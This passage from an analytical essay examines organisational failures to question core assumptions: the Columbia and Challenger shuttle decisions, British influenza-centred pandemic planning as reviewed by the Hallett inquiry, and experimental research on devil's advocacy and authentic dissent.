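In his request of 21 January, Rocha wrote bluntly that without better pictures the team's estimates might range from acceptable to "horrible", and asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. But he sent it to Shack, in his own engineering management, and the shuttle managers later regarded it as an engineer's wish rather than an operational need.

When the team learned that there would be no pictures, its members thought that managers had considered and rejected their request, but the refusal was partly a response to an earlier request from the photo analysts, which Hale had taken up. A contractor manager had also told Pam Madera, the team's other leader, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need", a phrase that team members could not explain to the board. They needed pictures to find out whether the wing was badly damaged,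 but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures. This reversed NASA's usual practice of requiring engineers to show that a flight was safe. The engineers' uncertainty should have been reason enough to get the pictures, since they were asking only for information and not for an end to the mission.

On 22 January Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal the "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" answer. He warned of "potentially grave hazards" and cited NASA's posters telling staff to speak up about anything unsafe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. On 23 January Conte offered to try to get the pictures through mission operations, but Rocha declined because he thought the shuttle managers would still have to agree.

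The engineers' own analysis also weakened their case. They estimated the damage with Crater, a model that Boeing had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times as large. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small debris. For the carbon panels on the wing's front edge, they used a similar model based on ice, which predicted that ice striking at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. In one of their scenarios the foam struck at 21 degrees, but they reasoned that it would not get through because foam was less dense than ice. The doubters therefore partly shared the belief that foam was harmless to the panels, which fits shared experience better than pressure to agree as an explanation.

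On 24 January so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some had to stand in the hallway. The team stressed the uncertainties but had dropped a slide saying it wanted pictures. An hour later Don McCormack, who had heard the briefing, summarised it for Ham's group without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" and said the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Ham asked whether the damage would be "a turnaround issue only", and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

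Ham had some doubts herself. On 21 January she had emailed her boss, Ron Dittemore, that NASA's argument for flying after the October foam loss "was lousy then and still is". The next day she asked whether it was safe to say that foam could never do dangerous damage, and Austin answered "NO". Calvin Schomburg, the shuttle managers' preferred tile expert, agreed that a large enough piece could destroy the shuttle, though he expected only a gouge this time. But he was not an expert on the carbon panels. Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, and the board concluded that her questions were mostly about whether the foam would delay it.

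Rocha became more comfortable with the analysis after talking to Boeing's engineers, and on 26 January he told his managers that there was no safety issue. The next day a manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed, and all did, though most of the centre's structural engineers still wanted pictures. If the managers had polled the engineers before re-entry, they might have heard unanimous support for landing as planned.

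After the accident, Dittemore publicly doubted that foam had caused it. In July 2003 investigators fired a block of foam at a carbon wing panel at close to the speed of the original strike, and it tore a hole about 16 inches wide. NASA had never tested the panels with large pieces of foam, though it could have done so at any time in the previous twenty years.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

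Sally Ride, an astronaut on the board, noticed "echoes" of the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven people. In unusually cold weather, rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the boosters, and hot gas had escaped through it. The seals had shown damage since the second shuttle flight.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended a delay. They discussed it with NASA in a teleconference of 34 people at three sites. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected to their proposed minimum launch temperature of 53°F and asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The engineer Roger Boisjoly said that he could not quantify the danger but knew that cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol then asked for a private discussion, in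 which only its managers voted. The managers came back and approved the launch. A NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying this decision. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and a 2006 chapter in a history published by NASA, she attributed it to three conditions that reinforced one another.

- **Normalisation of deviance** is the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal. When engineers first found damage to a seal, they calculated that the design could tolerate it. This became the precedent for accepting the next, slightly worse case. Flights without damage came in between and suggested that they had fixed the problem.
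- **A culture of production** developed because NASA set itself ambitious goals and the White House and Congress gave it too little money to meet them. NASA grounded the shuttle for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not hold up the schedule for a fault the shuttle seemed to tolerate.
- **Structural secrecy** is the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people meant to oversee it. Senior managers and safety staff depended on the engineering groups for information, so once those groups had accepted a risk, everyone above them heard that it was acceptable.

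Vaughan argues that NASA's managers followed the rules for reviewing and accepting risks, and that doing so convinced them the shuttle was safe. She rejects the popular view that they knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. She also rejects groupthink as an explanation, arguing that much of what Janis described was absent from the teleconference and that the rest came from NASA's structure and culture rather than group dynamics. The engineers who fell silent later testified that management's authority had intimidated them, that they were used to leaving decisions to managers, and that they lacked the figures to argue further.

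Other researchers did find groupthink in the decision to launch Challenger. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer (1989), in *Groupthink and the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, coded statements from the official accident report. Statements that fitted Janis's theory were about twice as common as those that contradicted it, and the proportion rose as the launch approached. Gregory Moorhead, Richard Ference and Chris Neck (1991), in *Group Decision Fiascoes Continue*, also found Janis's symptoms and suggested that time pressure and leadership style had made them more likely.

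Both studies relied heavily on an inquiry that was held after the outcome was known and had blamed a flawed decision process. Coding also cannot distinguish deference to an employer from a wish to agree, so it cannot settle the dispute with Vaughan. The engineers argued against the launch for much of the evening, and their own managers then excluded them from the vote. This is better described as the use of authority than as a wish for harmony. The inquiry also concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice "to accommodate a major customer", which supports the idea that organisations keep assumptions to protect their relationships.

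Vaughan's theory also has a weakness, because normalised deviance is much easier to recognise after an accident, and NASA accepted a great many faults that never destroyed a shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board endorsed her account in its chapter comparing the two accidents, but she had written most of that chapter, so this is not independent confirmation. Her case is stronger because she published it seven years before *Columbia*, and the history of the foam closely followed the pattern she had described. One important difference is that engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the seals before *Challenger*, whereas the board found no similar series of memos about the foam.

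### Why people keep quiet

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argue that silence at work often begins with managers. Managers who dislike criticism, or who believe that they know best and that disagreement is unhealthy, tend to centralise decisions and react badly to unwelcome news. Employees see this, compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless or risky. Managers then hear few objections and take this as agreement.

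The article proposes a theory without testing it, though it cites interviews with 260 employees of American organisations, more than 70% of whom said they were afraid to raise problems at work. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees and found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, followed by fear of damaging a relationship, and about a quarter thought speaking up would be pointless. The sample is small, and people may give flattering reasons for their own silence, but loyalty to a group does not seem to have been their main reason for keeping quiet.

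The theory fits *Columbia* quite well. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told the board that pressing their concerns would have risked ridicule from colleagues and managers. Rocha turned down Conte's offer because he expected it to fail. At NASA's Langley centre, the landing-gear specialist Bob Daugherty asked a colleague whether people were just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best". He arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tyres, which crews could survive only with difficulty. He sent his favourable results widely but showed the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers, and none of this reached Ham's group.

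The Abilene paradox describes another kind of silence. The management professor Jerry Harvey named it in 1974 after a family outing in Texas. On a very hot afternoon, four relatives drove 53 miles to Abilene for a bad meal, then found out that none of them had wanted to go. Each had agreed because they thought the others were keen. Harvey concluded that groups can fail by mishandling agreement, when all the members privately share an objection and none of them says so.

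Harvey's evidence was stories, some from his work as a consultant. Better evidence came from James Westphal and Michael Bednar, who surveyed outside directors of American companies in a study published in 2005. When a company was doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their worries about its strategy. This made them less likely to speak up, and the company more likely to keep the strategy. Richard Schanck had described the same mistake in the 1930s.

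The *Columbia* case differs from the trip to Abilene because the members of the Debris Assessment Team knew that their colleagues wanted pictures, and the shuttle managers really did think pictures unnecessary. The two groups misunderstood each other. The engineers believed that Ham had rejected their request, while she says she did not know they had made one. A frank conversation between Rocha and Ham would have cleared that up, but it might not have produced the pictures, because she also believed that nothing could be done about any damage.

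### What NASA changed

After *Challenger*, the official inquiry told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but, as Vaughan describes, did not give it that authority. Safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check, and later budget cuts reduced their numbers. During *Columbia*'s flight, safety representatives attended the meetings but challenged nothing.

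The board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* made 29 recommendations, and NASA had to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle could fly again, the journalist Graham Warwick reported. The recommendations included an independent engineering authority. The board also wanted NASA to make it a standard requirement to photograph every shuttle in orbit, so that no engineer would have to prove the pictures were needed. Intel's capacity rule had similarly spared its managers an argument about memory chips.

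NASA removed the foam ramps that had caused the accident, and crews inspected the heat protection in orbit on every later flight. But on the first of those flights, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, and NASA suspended flights to redesign it, according to BTW Media. Before the next launch, in 2006, O'Connor and NASA's chief engineer formally voted against flying because of the remaining foam, but the agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. O'Connor and the chief engineer did not try to block the launch, since the crew could take refuge on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went safely. O'Connor had left the question of pictures to the shuttle managers in 2003, but this time he put his objection on record and Griffin had to answer it.

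In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule had propulsion trouble on its first flight with astronauts and briefly lost the ability to manoeuvre near the space station. In an investigation report released in February 2026, NASA blamed "leadership missteps" and "cultural breakdowns" as well as faulty hardware. Jared Isaacman, the agency's new head, said that the wish for two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. In a letter to staff, quoted in *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*, he called decision-making and leadership a more troubling failure than the hardware. Michael Roberto, who had studied *Columbia* with two colleagues, thought many of the same problems had returned (*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, 2026).

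The two cases are similar in that a goal of the programme affected technical judgements. But in 2024 NASA studied the flight data, ran ground tests and brought the capsule home empty, so engineers did not have to prove that it would fail. The astronauts could also wait on the station for another spacecraft, which made it much easier to act on doubts than in 2003, when managers thought the crew had no alternative. Isaacman was not in charge in 2024, so he had less reason than most leaders to defend the agency's decisions.

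NASA faced a question more like the one about the foam when it examined the heat shield of Orion, the capsule for its Artemis missions to the Moon. After an uncrewed flight in 2022, engineers found that charred material had unexpectedly broken away from the shield in more than 100 places. NASA spent about two years looking for the cause and reproduced the damage in ground tests. In December 2024 it decided to fly the next crew with the same kind of shield but on a different path through the atmosphere. Charles Camarda, an astronaut on the first shuttle flight after *Columbia*, has argued publicly that NASA still did not understand the damage well enough. In Vaughan's account of both shuttle accidents, the first step was accepting a part that had not worked as designed. NASA did accept such a part on Orion, but only after testing its explanation for the damage.

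## British pandemic planning: preparing for influenza

British officials tested their pandemic plans in more than a dozen exercises between 2003 and 2018, but every pandemic they simulated was influenza. They expected influenza, and they thought that no government could stop a pandemic once it had begun. In January 2020 a coronavirus reached the UK instead, and by June 2023 officials had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19.

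The former judge Heather Hallett chairs the official inquiry, which obtained more than 200 witness statements about the UK's preparations. In her *Module 1 report* (2024), Hallett concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Several people with access to ministers had questioned the planning years earlier, and the documents she collected show what happened to their questions.

### An influenza strategy for every pandemic

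The Department of Health published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in November 2011, after a review of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009–10. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted it too. Nobody revised it over the next eight years, and it was still the only UK-wide pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

Officials planned for a virus that would give half the population symptoms and, without effective treatment, kill 2.5% of those who fell ill. In a population of 67 million, that would mean 837,500 deaths. Their stated aim was to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the three worst weeks.

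The strategy contained little about preventing these deaths. It said that containing a new virus, either where it emerged or when it reached the UK, would almost certainly be impossible, and that local measures were not expected to buy time. The government would advise people on hygiene and on staying at home when ill, encourage everyone who was well to carry on as normal, and impose legal restrictions only as a last resort.

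British planning rested on two core assumptions. One was that plans for influenza would also work for other respiratory diseases, which officials summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The other was that a pandemic would spread through the population whatever the government did. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the second assumption was by far the bigger error. He had reason to blame an inherited doctrine, since he had left the strategy in place for eighteen months, but he was probably right. Officials could have adapted a system of mass testing, tracing and isolation designed for influenza to a coronavirus. A coronavirus plan that still assumed the spread was inevitable would have been little better than the plan they had.

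### Two scenarios and the gap between them

Departments decided what to prepare for by relying on a national risk assessment from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office. For each kind of emergency, it contained a reasonable worst-case scenario, a challenging but plausible version of the event. The assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 each had two scenarios for human infectious diseases. In the 2019 edition, the scenario for pandemic influenza involved 820,000 deaths and the one for an emerging infectious disease involved 200.

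The influenza figure of 820,000 was some 4,100 times the other scenario's 200, partly because the Department of Health, which designed both scenarios, made opposite assumptions about what the government could do. It left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. In the other scenario, it assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The ratio therefore reflects more than the relative danger of the two diseases.

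The rest came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that emerged in China in 2002, infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774. An expert committee had advised in 2013 that another outbreak of this kind was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department used SARS as its only model despite this caveat.

Neither scenario covered a new virus that could spread as widely as influenza but that tracing and isolation might slow. Public Health England, the agency responsible for infectious diseases, planned for a few hundred cases at most. Four new treatment centres had eight beds between them for dangerous airborne diseases. An official who checked this capacity against the scenario it was planned for would have correctly found it adequate.

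The review of swine flu warned in 2010 that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. The risk assessments also gave false reassurance by repeatedly mentioning, between 2008 and 2019, a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked the government for this plan, she received only an interim plan that one health agency had written for itself in 2003. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

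### Narrow questions and similar advisers

The government had many scientific committees that might have noticed the gap, including the New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group (NERVTAG). Peter Horby, who chaired NERVTAG from 2018, told the inquiry that the Department of Health largely set its agenda, with "no expectation or explicit encouragement to consider issues beyond the specific commissions". Another member, the virologist Wendy Barclay, said that these commissions filled the agendas and left no time to think about viruses other than influenza or about the full range of responses. She had assumed that other committees were discussing those subjects.

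The committee on dangerous pathogens concentrated on small outbreaks of severe diseases. Andrew Pollard, chairman of the committee on vaccination, said that as far as he knew the department had never asked it about pandemics other than influenza, though its members could have advised on them. In an emergency the government convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) to bring such advice together. No body did this between emergencies, so the members of different committees, unlike the students in the hidden-profile experiments, had no common meeting at which to share what they knew.

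Jonathan Van-Tam, NERVTAG's first chairman, defended the arrangement. In his view the group "responds to requests and will confine its advice to the brief provided", as a government committee should, and departments ought to ask better questions. This is a reasonable way to keep busy experts focused, but it fails to test core assumptions because officials will not think to ask about something they take for granted. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer from 2019, suggested that committees spend about a fifth of their time on subjects the government has not raised. Even he thought it would be very surprising if, between emergencies, scientists raised something as drastic as mandatory quarantine unless a senior politician had asked.

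The advisers also came from similar, mostly biomedical, disciplines. Whitty said he and his colleagues on SAGE were not competent to judge the economic side of a pandemic. His predecessor, Sally Davies, wanted ministers to hear about the effects on the economy, education and social wellbeing as well. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said nobody had thought of a lockdown as a possible policy until China began one in 2020.

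A shortage of economists helps to explain why nobody had estimated the cost of closing schools and businesses, but it does not explain why containment received so little attention. Contact tracing and quarantine are old public health methods, and the committees were full of people who knew them. However, British advisers had no experience of needing these methods on a large scale. The UK had only one confirmed case of SARS, and that patient infected nobody else.

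South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people in 2015 during an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease. It then built up its laboratories and isolation rooms. Taiwan had drawn similar lessons from SARS. In early 2020 both countries quickly found and isolated people who might have Covid-19. According to Hallett, one of the most striking differences was that people in East Asia believed the right infrastructure could halt a virus. This comparison is good evidence that shared experience helped keep the British assumption in place, though the countries differed in other ways.

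### Doubts that reached the top

Ministers usually received one agreed view from their advisers. Oliver Letwin, who oversaw resilience policy under David Cameron, said it would have been absurd for him to overrule scientists, but that an amateur could have asked, "Have they asked the right questions?" Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, could not recall anyone advising him that the strategy needed updating. He admitted that he and his colleagues spent far too little time and energy studying the danger or questioning the consensus.

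Some advisers disagreed with how the government was planning. In October 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Cameron, then prime minister, about that year's risk assessment. Departments, he said, used it fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but only "variably" for decisions about prevention. He made the same point to Cabinet Office officials in June and October 2014, and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record".

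Nobody seems to have told Walport he was wrong. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat held workshops in 2014 that recommended more attention to prevention. In March 2017 the board overseeing the next risk assessment said that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable but should not make the document less agile. The 2019 assessment still contained an influenza scenario without countermeasures.

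Unlike the NASA engineers' request for pictures, which never properly reached the manager in charge, Walport's doubts reached the prime minister in writing. But they may have been easy to set aside, because he was commenting on planning for every kind of emergency, not only pandemics, and his letter recommended approving the assessment. Officials could agree with him without changing any particular plan.

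### SARS, Exercise Alice and Exercise Cygnus

Warnings about Britain's ability to contain an outbreak had begun with SARS. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003, showed that England and Wales lacked a national response plan and had weaknesses in contact tracing, quarantine, border checks and protective equipment. Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote that year that the country could not rely on quick fixes each time a threat appeared, and he called for more laboratory capacity, contact tracers and isolation beds. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that tracing, quarantine and isolation at home had controlled SARS abroad without a rapid test, vaccine or effective treatment. It also warned that the British public health system had few staff to spare for a long outbreak. By 2020 no part of the UK had a tracing system that could expand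 to deal with a pandemic.

Exercise Alice, in February 2016, came closest to the situation the UK would face four years later. Officials from the Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England imagined three patients arriving in hospital with MERS. The imagined outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had managed its own outbreak, and discussed isolating people in hotels and whether the law allowed it.

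They agreed on 12 actions. These included a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The Department of Health had commissioned the exercise and was responsible for assigning the actions, but assigned none. Its most senior official, Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that the department had pursued some of them in part. It did not complete the paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine.

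In September 2016 the department's board acknowledged that there would be "significant issues" if it had to track or quarantine thousands of people. The department had paused a study of quarantine in East Asia to free staff for other work, and the study was still paused in 2020. The Local Government Association, whose members would have had to help carry out any quarantine, did not hear of Exercise Alice until the autumn of 2022.

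Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was far larger. More than 950 people took part over three days, including representatives of 13 government departments. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 deaths. By then it was too late to contain the virus, so participants could practise only the response that the strategy already prescribed.

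The plan failed even on those terms. The exercise's report concluded that the UK's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals and care homes could not take in enough extra patients, and services could not manage so many deaths. During the exercise, officials asked Hunt to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country to save more lives overall. He refused, and officials later wrote new rules for making such decisions. His objection improved a procedure within the plan but did not change the plan's premise.

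In February 2017 ministers came close to reconsidering the premise itself. At a meeting of a National Security Council sub-committee attended by Theresa May, then prime minister, they agreed that planners should describe pandemics with different characteristics. They also asked whether non-essential workers should stay at home, and requested work on "more radical measures" to control transmission. These requests, from people with full authority, were the beginning of what Argyris called double-loop learning.

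The following month, the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work. Its plan of April 2017 covered hospital capacity, social care, the management of deaths and a draft emergency law, but left out the three requests. Hallett calls these important omissions but doesn't explain how they came about. The sub-committee never met again, so the ministers who had made the requests had no further meeting where they could notice the omissions. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete.

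Hancock said the board's existence reassured him when he took office. His department abandoned the 2011 strategy once the pandemic began. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, described lockdown as an intervention "contrived in real time", with no guidelines for when to use it.

### What witnesses meant by groupthink

Many witnesses, including Cameron, Osborne, Hunt, Letwin, Davies and Whitty, blamed groupthink at least in part. Two rejected the explanation: Jenny Harries, head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on the structure of public health services. Kirchhelle argued that the system's weaknesses had been well known before Covid-19 and that "warnings were not acted on as a result of selective official memory capture".

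Hallett defines groupthink as people in a group tending to think about the same things in the same way. This is much broader than Janis's theory, in which members suppress doubts because they want to agree. Her definition would also cover people who think alike only because they learned the same things in the same jobs. She accepts that the word only describes an outcome, and offers two possible explanations for it. Either nobody had thought of the neglected questions, or those who had could not persuade enough other people to act.

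Both seem to have happened. The committees largely failed to consider a pandemic of another kind, while Walport and the ministers who met in February 2017 raised questions that officials then left unanswered. There is little sign in either case that people held back for the sake of harmony. Hallett writes that advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views, but most of her evidence on this point concerns narrow commissions and full agendas. Barclay, for example, described a lack of time.

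Blaming groupthink was also convenient for some of the witnesses who did so. Cameron, Hunt and Osborne had all held high office while the assumption went unchallenged, and it is easier to admit a shared fault than a personal one. Hallett thought everyone involved in the planning was partly responsible, but she mainly blamed those who had led the responsible organisations.

### Was influenza a reasonable choice?

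Planners were right to put influenza at the top of the list. The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed about 228,000 people in the UK, and others followed in 1957, 1968 and 2009. Experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett agrees that it was and remains the largest predictable one. Two of the inquiry's experts said it would be unreasonable to expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown pathogen on the scale of Covid-19.

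Specialists knew before 2020 that a coronavirus could cause a pandemic, although several government departments called the pandemic a black swan, meaning an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In 2017 and 2018 the World Health Organization included SARS and MERS on its list of diseases that urgently needed research, and in 2018 it added "Disease X" to represent an unknown pathogen. The list left out influenza because vaccines for it already existed, so it is not evidence that a coronavirus pandemic was more likely than an influenza pandemic.

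Giving influenza high priority would not justify the belief that a pandemic must run its course. Davies said it would have been helpful to ask afresh, "do we let flu pass through the population?" That question would have been worth asking even if the next pandemic had been influenza, because the scenario involved more than 800,000 deaths.

It is less certain that containment would have worked. Infection without symptoms was rare with SARS but common with Covid-19, so methods that had stopped SARS might well have failed against Covid-19. The early success of South Korea and Taiwan suggests that these methods could at least have bought time. Hallett thinks investment in testing and tracing would plainly have been worthwhile, although she left the detailed study of such measures to later reports. Even if she is wrong, the criticism of the planners stands, because they had not analysed whether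 the investment would be worthwhile.

Pandemic planning was short of money and staff. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said that the Secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" to prepare for several pandemic scenarios. In August 2017 she reported that the Department of Health had committed too few resources to the work that followed Cygnus. From January 2019 her unit paused nearly everything else to work on Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit", since the government could redeploy about 15,000 extra staff when Covid-19 arrived.

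Brexit delayed work on the influenza plan, but most of the decisions to leave out containment came earlier. The Department of Health had paused its quarantine study in 2016, and the readiness board dropped the questions about transmission in April 2017. The board had also missed its original deadline of early 2018. In November 2018 officials noted that the 2011 strategy needed a "refresh", by which they meant a minor update. With more staff they would probably have finished a better plan for influenza. The shortage of money was also partly due to priorities. Between 2009 and January 2020 the government's health research institute, which spends more than £1 billion a year, committed about £3.8 million to studies that scientists could start as soon as a pandemic began.

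Officials could also point to good international rankings. In the 2019 Global Health Security Index the UK came second overall and first for rapid response to an epidemic, but only 11th for the strength of its health system and 26th for its exposure to biological risks. Hancock said officials had assured him the UK was among the best-placed countries in the world, and that he regarded the World Health Organization's praise as authoritative. Such praise probably made ministers less inclined to ask questions. But the index appeared eight years after the strategy, so it can explain little of the delay in revising it. Because a ranking compares countries with one another, it may also miss a weakness most of them share. Osborne said that, as far as he knew, no Western treasury had planned for a population staying at home for months.

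### The red-team recommendation

The ninth of Hallett's ten recommendations deals most directly with unexamined assumptions. She wanted each of the four governments to use red teams, groups from outside government and the civil service, to challenge the evidence, policies and advice behind emergency planning. The teams would include people who knew nothing about the subject but were good at critical thinking, and ministers would hear their conclusions. She reasoned that outsiders would not share the institution's habits of thought and would have less to fear from asking awkward questions.

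The Ministry of Defence had already published guidance on red teams in 2010, and a review under the government's chief scientific adviser had recommended them for rare, severe risks in 2011. Officials had also used outside "challenge groups" when preparing the risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, which all contained the mistaken pair of scenarios. At least one of these groups had a narrow brief and little say in what it examined. A red team may therefore repeat the failure of the scientific committees if the department it is supposed to challenge sets its questions. Psychologists have also tested whether appointed critics change decisions even when they are free to choose what to examine.

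In its reply, published on 16 January 2025, the UK government (2025) agreed that red teams are effective and promised to strengthen the existing central capability and tell departments more clearly when to use them. It did not promise that the members would come from outside, and Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* described ministers as non-committal on this point. The government also mentioned a crisis management course covering red teams and groupthink, which more than 680 civil servants took in six months.

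The UK government made a more substantial promise about the risk assessment, saying it would create eight permanent groups of outside experts, each with an independent chairperson. The experts would set their own agendas and hear what officials had done with their advice, which would remedy two of the faults that Horby and Barclay had described. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), a progress report from July, shows that expert groups had already contributed to one round of the assessment. Economists and specialists on vulnerable people were to join the next round. These groups examine the assessment of risks, but Hallett also wanted outsiders to challenge strategies and advice.

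| Hallett's recommendation | UK government's position by July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Stop relying on a single worst-case scenario | The 2022 assessment already had more general pandemic scenarios. A review of the method would begin in late 2025. |
| Hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | A national exercise was due in 2025. Later ones would have to compete with exercises for other emergencies. |
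| Publish the findings of each exercise within three months | Agreed in principle, though a report on a large national exercise might take up to 12 months. |
| Stop giving one department the lead on emergencies that affect the whole country | Rejected. The lead department remains, but the Cabinet Office now shares the leadership. |

The last row matters for core assumptions because one department had written both the scenarios and the strategy that depended on them. The Cabinet Office's new role adds a second reviewer, but the Cabinet Office had also approved the earlier risk assessments.

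Scotland moved slowly on red teams. According to the Scottish Government's January progress report, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), ministers had promised a year earlier to have "scoped the potential" by July 2025. Hallett had complained about this sort of language after counting ten uses of "scope" or "scoping" in the UK's 2023 strategy for biological threats.

The national exercise, called Pegasus, was the first chance to see whether the planners' assumptions had changed. The UK government designed it around a "novel infectious disease" instead of influenza and said it would include a red team. Officials also planned to use its interim findings in a new pandemic strategy. In July 2025 the Cabinet Office hoped it would be published that autumn, more than five years after ministers abandoned the 2011 strategy.

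## Assigned dissent in experiments and in Israeli military intelligence

For nearly four hundred years the Catholic Church had an official, popularly called the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. Companies and armies later borrowed the title for anyone they appoint to attack a plan. Objections from someone whose job is to object are called assigned dissent, as distinct from authentic dissent, which comes from someone who believes the objection. The red teams that Hallett recommended for British emergency planning are a form of assigned dissent.

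Appointing a single critic is attractive because an organisation can do it while keeping its staff, partners and habits. Psychologists have tested how much such a person helps, and Israeli military intelligence has had a unit of appointed critics since the 1970s.

### Devil's advocates and counter-plans

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups of business students to discuss a company's strategy. In devil's advocacy, half of the group drew up a plan and the other half criticised it without offering one of their own. In dialectical inquiry, the second half wrote a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the two halves debated until they agreed. The remaining groups looked for a solution that everyone could accept. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than the search for consensus,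 and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again and to accept their group's decision.

Dialectical inquiry may do better on assumptions because writing a plan from opposite assumptions requires first working out what the original plan assumes. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared the groups' work with that of their individual members. Groups using either conflict method did better than their average member and made better use of their members' abilities than the consensus groups.

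Charles Schwenk combined the laboratory studies in a 1990 meta-analysis. He found that devil's advocacy worked better than taking an expert's advice without criticism, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence that these techniques improve group decisions, but De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe it as a finding about individuals exposed to a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out that the techniques impose a structure on the discussion, which might help even without disagreement.

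### When the critic means it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that assigned dissent is a poor substitute for authentic dissent. An early experiment by her and her colleagues suggested that people who face a devil's advocate mostly think of further arguments for what they already believe. Participants in that study did not know the advocate's real opinion, so Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied what participants knew. Some were not told the advocate's opinion, some knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, and some knew that the advocate privately disagreed with it. The authentic dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of these advocates.

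The sincere advocate believed the objection, and the others knew this, yet the objection had less effect than when nobody had assigned it. The assignment itself seems to have weakened it. However, the experiment measured the number and quality of solutions people thought of, not whether a group abandons a false belief.

It can be quite rational to discount an appointed critic. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5% chance that an assumption is false. A critic who must always object will do so whether the assumption is true or false, so the mere fact of an objection should leave the estimate at 5%. Only the content of the argument can change it. Now suppose that a colleague with no such duty objects to 60% of false assumptions and 10% of true ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the assumption is false, given her objection, is

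0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24

Her objection raises the estimate from 5% to 24% before she has given any reasons. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any critic who objects regardless of the evidence.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all the members favoured the same option, and in others one member favoured a different one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from seeking mainly information that supported their preferred option, partly because it made members less confident.

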